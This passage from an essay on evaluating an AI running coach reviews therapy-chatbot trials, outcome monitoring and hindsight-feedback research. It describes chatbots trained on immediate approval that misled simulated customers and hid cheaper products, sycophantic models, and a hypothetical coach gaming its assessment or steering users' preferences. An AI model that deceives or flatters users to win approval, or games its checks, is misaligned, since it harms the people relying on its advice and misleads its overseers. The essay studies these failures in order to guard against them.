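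### Routine outcome monitoring

Many clinics now use routine outcome monitoring, in which clients regularly complete a questionnaire during treatment and the therapist sees the results. Some systems also compare each client's progress with the expected progress and warn the therapist when a client falls behind.

Such warnings can catch deterioration that therapists miss. Walfish and colleagues recount that in the research behind *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk for treatment failure* (2005), therapists correctly predicted only 1 of the 40 clients who would leave therapy worse off. The therapists expected 91 per cent of clients to do well, but 40 per cent did. A questionnaire with rules based on expected progress identified all the clients who deteriorated, 85 per cent of them by their third session. This is encouraging for a stopping rule, although a rule can catch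 everyone if it raises enough false alarms, and each false alarm would make the runner miss some training.

Warning therapists that a client is in trouble can help, though it does not guarantee improvement. In trials described by the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, therapists saw progress reports for a random half of their clients and worked as usual with the others. The reports made no difference for most clients, but among those the system flagged as likely to do badly, alerts reduced deterioration by one third to two thirds, depending on the method.

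Estimates of the overall benefit have varied. According to *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry*, an early meta-analysis of three studies found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average client whose therapist received feedback would do better than about 65 per cent of clients whose therapists did not. A later meta-analysis of 12 studies found an effect of only 0.10, which lowers that figure to 54 per cent, and found no effect at follow-up.

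*Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders*, a trial protocol, cites meta-analyses that found small to medium effects and fewer dropouts, but warns that many of the studies were poor. In some, the outcome measure was not independent of the measures used to monitor clients during treatment. A therapist who sees the same questions every week may learn to improve the answers without improving the client's life. The coach's assessor should therefore use one set of questions for the weekly warnings and another to judge growth.

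### Trials of therapy chatbots

Therapy chatbots resemble the coach in some ways, and researchers have tested several in randomised trials. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau et al.) compared a chatbot called Therabot with a waiting list among 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms improved significantly with Therabot. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that two professors there led the trial "with their Therabot software", so Therabot's developers were also testing it.

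A larger trial shows why a comparison group matters even when a product seems to work. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes*, randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Anxiety fell by 0.9 points on a 21-point scale in the Kai group and rose by 1.2 points in each of the others. Comparing Kai users only before and after would have credited the chatbot with less than half of the benefit suggested by the comparison with the other groups. That comparison made the product look better, whereas in the example of the two running schedules the comparison group made the programme look worse.

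Those results are still open to doubt. Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge that every outcome was self-reported and that participants' expectations may have influenced their answers. Students could use Kai at any hour, whereas group therapy met once a week, so the extra access may explain part of the difference. Only 64 per cent of participants completed the three-month follow-up. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, by the same researchers, reports very similar results for 995 students, but it appears to describe the same trial and so should not count as a second positive result.

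A purpose-built therapy app may help little more than an ordinary chatbot. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, a therapy app, with ChatGPT and with no treatment among 147 adults over three weeks. On one of two depression questionnaires, both chatbot groups improved more than the untreated group, by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any outcome. University researchers led the trial, but they recruited some participants through another app owned by ChatMind's parent company, and all outcomes were again self-assessed.

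Other trials have had more basic weaknesses:

- *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline* describes a trial in Hong Kong of a chatbot that the researchers had developed themselves. All 62 people in the chatbot group completed the questionnaires before and after, but only 41 people in the hotline group did, which makes the groups hard to compare.
- *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* compared two versions of the chatbot Woebot without telling participants which one they had. That was a good way to keep expectations equal, but the trial lasted two weeks and had no follow-up.
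- *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) followed 299 users for up to a year, which is long enough to be informative about the coach. But it was not a randomised trial, and it enrolled people with at least moderate symptoms, many of whom might have improved anyway.

Two trials went beyond questionnaires. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being*, assigned 60 Afghan women to GPT-4 with instructions to be supportive, GPT-4 without them, or a waiting list. Besides mental health, they analysed the emotions, tone and pronouns in the chats. This helps because people may misjudge how they are doing, but a chatbot can influence how people write to it, so the language in its own chats would not be an independent measure of growth. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy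 (CBT) using generative AI*, studied how much people engaged with therapy, but someone can use an app a great deal without growing. Several of these researchers work for Limbic, a company that makes AI therapy software.

The symptom questionnaires in these trials are still much better evidence than endorsement. People report how often they have felt anxious or low in the past two weeks, which is harder to answer with a story about what their suffering meant. Researchers also gave the questionnaires to people who had not used the chatbot. But none of these trials appears to have used raters who didn't know which treatment people had received, and none tested whether a more painful version of a treatment did more good than a gentler one.

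*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms*, a meta-analysis, found that the chatbots reduced depression by an average of 0.40 standard deviations and had almost no effect on anxiety. Satisfaction scores could not have revealed that difference. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) argues more broadly that satisfaction surveys and empathy ratings do not measure what determines whether a mental-health chatbot is safe.

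### Objections to measuring growth

Some growth may be impossible to measure. The runner might have come to terms with her father's death on her long runs, and no timed test or puzzle would detect that. The assessor may detect some of these changes by asking an open question at the end and having people who don't know her schedule read the answers.

Runners on the gentler schedule also had long runs and time to think, so unmeasured growth would favour the hard schedule only if hardship produced more of it. Anyone who believes it did needs a reason. Both schedules may also have done harm that nobody measured. The measured benefit of the extra hardship was at most 1 point, and its effect on everything else is unknown.

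A more serious worry is that the check replaces the runner's view of her life with an assessor's, which the designer wanted to avoid by asking her. Letting her choose the goals answers much of this, because the check then measures how much the extra hardship contributed to what she wanted, a factual question she can't answer alone. She can learn that it contributed almost nothing and still say she is glad of the year, but the company would then have no grounds for telling the next runner that the hardship is necessary.

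Her January goals may not cover what she values by December. If she discovers in June that she loves coaching beginners, a check based on race times and patience will miss it. She could add goals later, but then the coach might influence which ones she adds. One compromise is to report results for the original and later goals separately. People who chose different goals are also hard to compare, since one runner may have set an easy target and another an almost impossible one. Random assignment helps because easy and difficult goals should be about equally common on both schedules.

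The check would also be intrusive. It collects medical information, weekly reports of pain and a friend's opinion of the runner, though the friend never signed up for the app. A company could misuse or lose these records, and filling in forms every week could become another hardship. However, about 3,140 volunteers would be enough to compare the two schedules, even if the app had a million users. An outside body could hold their records and give the company only the averages.

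Volunteers may not resemble other users, and the people most at risk may be the least willing to take part. Dropouts can skew the results in a similar way. Suppose 64 per cent of runners on the hard schedule returned for the final assessment with an average gain of 6 points, and the rest had gained nothing. The average gain for the whole group would be 3.8 points, which is lower than the 5 points for the gentler schedule, assuming nobody was missing there. The assessor should try hard to reach everyone who dropped out, and report how the result would change if those who could not be reached had done badly.

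### When the check becomes a target

Goodhart's law could also apply to the check itself. If a company rewards the coach for the 6-point gain, the coach can have runners practise the patience task, or encourage those likely to do badly to leave before the final assessment. This would repeat the original problem with a proxy that is more expensive to measure.

Keeping some measures secret partly solves this. The developer might know that the assessor will test patience, but not with which task. If gains rise on the tests the developer knows about and stay flat on the hidden ones, the coach has probably learned to teach to the test. The assessor should change the hidden tasks regularly, because runners may later describe them to the coach.

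Even hidden measures become less reliable if the company keeps learning the exact results and picks whichever version of the coach scored well by chance. The assessor can slow this decline by testing only versions that the company seriously intends to release, and by reporting only whether a version passed. The drawback is that the company would learn less about how to improve the coach. It could use its own measures for development, as long as it did not treat them as evidence that the finished coach works.

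The assessor should also be independent of the developer. Therabot's developers may have run their trial impeccably, but people who have spent years building a product have an interest in the result. The therapists Walfish and colleagues surveyed had a similar interest in their own results. An outside auditor should choose the sample, hold the hidden measures and have the right to publish the results whatever they are.

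Even a formally independent auditor may not be independent enough if the company chooses and pays it, because it then has reason to keep the company happy, much as the coach is rewarded for getting a yes. A regulator or an industry fund could choose the auditor instead and set the fee in advance. The auditor would still depend on the company for access to the coach's conversations and for an accurate list of everyone who started the programme, including those who quit in April. Without that list, the auditor could miss the people whom the programme hurt most, even if it measured the remaining runners perfectly.

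## Changing the training signal and limiting what endorsement can license

An independent check can show that an AI coach misleads runners, but only after a company has built the coach. A developer could act earlier by training the coach on a better signal, and could also limit what anyone does with a runner's answer. When researchers trained models on users' approval, adding safety examples and filtering out harmful conversations had mixed results. Another approach is to change what people know when they rate the AI.

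### Rating advice after seeing its results

A person who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare this with hindsight feedback by defining two values for a conversation. Take a customer who asks a shop's chatbot about televisions. Let s be the facts about the television she buys, and let U(s; θ) be how well the purchase serves her preferences, θ. Then

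foresight value = the average of U(s; θ) over what she believes about s after the conversation

hindsight value = the average of U(s; θ) over what a separate model of the world predicts about s.

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot leaves her 90 per cent sure that the television is suitable, the television's foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the world model gives it only a 10 per cent chance of being suitable, its hindsight value is −0.8. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by lying to her, but not the hindsight value, as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input.

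Liang and colleagues tested this on simulated customers who chose among three products. Each customer needed a particular feature, and only the chatbot could see which products had it. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the feature scored −1. Anyone who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price she paid, so paying twice as much as necessary scored 0.5.

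A larger language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, and the researchers trained small chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons. The customer judged the chatbots either right after talking to them (immediate feedback) or after making a purchase and finding out whether it had the feature (hindsight feedback).

In one experiment, training on immediate feedback raised customers' satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average score for their purchases fell to −0.71, so at least 71 per cent of them must have bought something that lacked what they needed. Training with simulated hindsight raised both satisfaction, to 0.41, and purchase scores, to 0.18. The researchers found similar patterns for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

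The world model doesn't have to be very accurate. The purchase score still reached 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model was used as the simulator. The simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot can't get a higher reward by exaggerating.

But looking back on a purchase doesn't show a customer what else she could have bought. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot told her about a suitable one for $950 but not another for $770. She bought the expensive one and had no reason to complain, because she learned only that it had the racks she wanted. A runner who never hears of a gentler schedule is in the same position.

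The researchers also ran a study in which 200 people did similar shopping tasks, half with a chatbot trained on one kind of feedback and half with a chatbot trained on the other. People rated the chatbot before and after finding out whether anything they had bought met the requirement. To measure regret, the researchers then had buyers choose whether to keep or return the product.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
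|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, but those ratings were correlated with the quality of people's purchases only when the chatbot had learned from hindsight rather than immediate feedback. Quick approval may therefore be more informative when the adviser is honest. The purchases were imaginary, though, and the task took about five minutes.

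### How a hard year differs from a television

Liang and colleagues fixed each customer's requirement before the conversation, and nothing the chatbot said could change it. In their formulas, θ does not vary over time. The runner's preferences change over the year, partly because of the coach. The runner also keeps talking to the coach after the fracture, whereas the customer's conversation ends before she finds out what she has bought.

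Part of the runner's year resembles a purchase. Someone rating the coach's message from April could see a simulated scan from May, the number of weeks she missed and her finishing time. This would penalise advice to run through the pain much more reliably than asking her in December. The rater would also need to see how a gentler schedule might have turned out. Otherwise the coach could leave out that option, as the chatbot left out the cheaper dishwasher.

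Whether the year was worth it also depends on how she interprets it. If a developer simulates her December answer with the coach's messages included, a flattering story about the fracture can raise the reward again. Leaving the messages out prevents this, because the simulation then predicts what she would have said without those conversations. But it also means the coach gets no reward for any real help it gave her in making sense of the year.

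Leaving out the messages would not stop the coach from being rewarded for making her training harder. Language models learn from human writing, which often describes hardship as turning out well. A simulated runner might therefore rate a year with a fracture as more worthwhile than an uneventful one, and training the coach on such answers would favour schedules that cause fractures. A developer could test whether this happens by comparing simulated answers with those of real runners on both kinds of schedule.

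A longer delay may not help either. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight feedback gets closer to the ideal as the rater sees more of the future. Suppose each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the rewards possible at any step span a range of R. Seeing N steps ahead then misjudges the difference between two ways of acting by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit falls from about 3.1 after 10 steps to 0.05 after 50. But the proof assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed, and the coach can keep changing the runner's preferences while she waits.

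### Asking at several later times

Researchers can also collect people's actual hindsight instead of simulating it. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that asks people to rate the same AI conversation twice. BITE first asks for ratings when the conversation ends, then monitors the person's email for something related, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. When it finds a match, it shows the conversation again and asks for new ratings.

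Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. The second time, they lowered their trust rating in 32 cases and raised it in 8. That shift was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers tested five kinds of rating with so few people that it may be due to chance.

The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned it was no longer in force. Another found an AI's recipe confusing once she tried to cook from it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better judgement from hindsight bias, and they didn't train a model on the ratings.

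BITE shows people the original conversation, and doing the same for the runner could help her. Before answering in December, she could reread what she wrote in April. If the coach had since persuaded her that the pain was mild, rereading her messages might remind her that it wasn't.

People's answers can also change without any adviser trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions over several sessions. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their response to the same question about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and did so more often when the choice was difficult. AI models were worse at predicting the choices of people whose answers were least stable.

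This makes it hard to interpret a change in one runner's answer. Suppose her answers depart at random from her settled view 10 per cent of the time. Any two answers will disagree 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), even if she never changes her mind. A no in July after a yes in December would therefore be weak evidence that the coach had misled her. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show why people change them, and they recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

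Comparing groups would be more reliable. A company could randomly choose half of its runners to stop using the coach after the race, then ask everyone again the next summer. If endorsement fell further among those who had stopped, the December figure probably depended on continued contact with the coach, though the company still wouldn't know which answer was right.

### Endorsement as a limit instead of a target

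In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran use a reflective-endorsement condition to limit what an AI may do. Under this condition, the runner judges the whole year by the preferences she has at the end of it. Within that limit, the AI tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being. A coach designed this way gains nothing by making a satisfied runner more enthusiastic. It can still gain by changing a runner's no to a yes, if her no would rule out a schedule that scores well on its estimate of her well-being.

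The conditions that accompany reflective endorsement therefore matter a great deal. One limits how far the AI may shift people's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor:

d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]) ≤ δ at every time t.

Here π is the AI's way of acting, π₀ is the baseline, E is the average over possible outcomes, and d measures the distance between the two average sets of preferences. The sum of these distances over time must also stay within a budget. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits only the size of the gap, so a coach could produce the largest permitted gap in a week.

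A company that estimated averages across all its users could miss serious influence on a few, just as it could miss targeted validation. To protect those few, it would have to estimate what each user would have valued without the coach, which it can't observe.

Another condition is that the AI should not, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. For forecasts, Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose 30 per cent of runners become more patient after a stress fracture. A runner who thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of being one of them has an expected error of 0.21. If the coach makes her 90 per cent sure, her expected error rises to 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57, which would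 break the condition.

That would be a useful protection against false stories, but the company needs to check outcomes to learn the 30 per cent figure. The condition also covers only factual errors. Someone could test the claim that "the fracture made you patient", but perhaps not that "the fracture gave your year its meaning".

Kanwal and Tran also want an AI to avoid setting people's immediate wants, goals and values against one another, and to keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. In April, keeping the runner's options open would favour rest, because she can resume training after an unnecessary week off but can't undo a fracture.

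Kanwal and Tran propose these conditions but ran no experiments on them. They leave open how to measure preferences and how strict each limit should be. They also accept that it can be wrong to protect a person's existing course from influence, for instance when that course involves addiction.

### Removing the incentive to influence the runner

A coach under a limit can still gain reward by influencing the runner's judgement, up to that limit. A developer could instead try to design a reward that doesn't increase when the coach influences that judgement. In Dynamic Reward MDPs, where an AI's actions can change the person's preferences, some objectives reduce the incentive to influence the person. Kanwal and Tran note that these objectives also reduce performance.

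In one version for the coach, the company could collect training logs and endorsements from runners the coach never talks to, who followed a timetable without any commentary, and train a model to predict endorsement from the logs. It would then base the coach's reward on this prediction instead of the runner's own answer. Suppose the model predicts a 60 per cent chance that she endorses her schedule. A story about the fracture might make her 85 per cent likely to endorse it, but the prediction would stay at 60 per cent, so telling the story would not increase the coach's reward.

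Helpful conversation would earn no reward either. A coach that truthfully told the runner the fracture wasn't her fault might spare her months of self-blame, but the predictor would not measure that benefit. The company would have to reward such help separately, and whatever it used to recognise good conversation could end up rewarding flattery again. The prediction would also be least reliable for unusual schedules, because few people in the logs would have followed similar ones.

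Removing the reward may not stop a model that has learned from human writing to give every injury story a hopeful ending. The schedule can also influence the judges, so the predictor may learn to score pointless effort highly. Still, this objective would remove the coach's reward for persuading the runner to say yes, and a company could first compare it with ordinary endorsement training using simulated runners.

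### Rules for using the answer

A company can also restrict what it does with endorsements, no matter how it trained the coach. The case for the rules below rests mainly on argument. Experiments on training and persuasion show why a company might need such rules, but they did not test whether the rules protect people.

Users' objections should be enough to stop a hardship, but their endorsement should never be enough to justify one. If most runners say the dawn sessions weren't worth it, the company has good reason to drop them. If most say they were, the company still needs to check outcomes before telling new runners that the sessions are necessary. Dropping unendorsed hardships may deprive a few people of something useful, as in the example of the 100 hardships. This rule reduces what the coach can gain from endorsement, but the coach may still try to prevent objections, so the rule can't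 replace better training.

Consent has to come before the hardship, because endorsing it afterwards doesn't count as consent. The company should ask the runner again before it makes the programme much harder. She can't know in January exactly what April will feel like, so she must also be free to change her mind.

If she asks for relief, the coach should ease the schedule without first trying to persude her to continue. Some runners will then miss a race they would have been glad to finish, especially those who signed up because they tend to give up. Such runners could ask in advance for one reminder of their reasons whenever they want to skip a session because they are tired. The coach should not give this reminder when a runner is injured, because running on a fracture may do lasting damage, while a runner who stops too soon can enter next year's race.

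The system that gains from endorsement should not be the one that asks for it. If a separate interviewer asks, the coach can't choose the wording, the timing or which runners are asked. BITE shows this is practical by collecting ratings of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini without the chatbots asking for them. But Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not compare these ratings with answers the chatbots collected themselves, so their study doesn't show whether the separation made people more accurate.

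An independent interviewer can't undo a year of the coach's stories, but the questions may still help. One BITE participant said the repeated surveys made her more aware of how affirming the AI tended to be. If someone else gave the runner a short survey in April and August, it might similarly remind her that she is free to disagree with her coach.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Some developers have published rules that address parts of this problem. Claude's constitution, by Askell and colleagues, says Claude should be "diplomatically honest" and avoid flattering people or encouraging reliance that isn't in their interest. It treats reliance as more acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

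That test is hypothetical and concerns what someone would think after careful reflection, whereas the coach collects what the runner says after a year of its influence. A company that tried to approximate the test by training a model on users' answers would recreate the coach's problem. The test is also about reliance on an AI, and a rule that lets people rely on Claude for code they would rather not write themselves does not support prolonging anyone's pain.

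OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI expanded the Model Spec in early 2025, it wanted future models to be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI still released a sycophantic update in April 2025.

Both companies now also measure how their models behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise was proportionate. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about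 relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

A runner who asks what her fracture was for is having a conversation closer to the spiritual ones than to a request for a training schedule. A company that looks only at the overall rate of 9 per cent could therefore overrate its coach. The company should test the coach specifically on conversations where people are trying to work out what their suffering meant.
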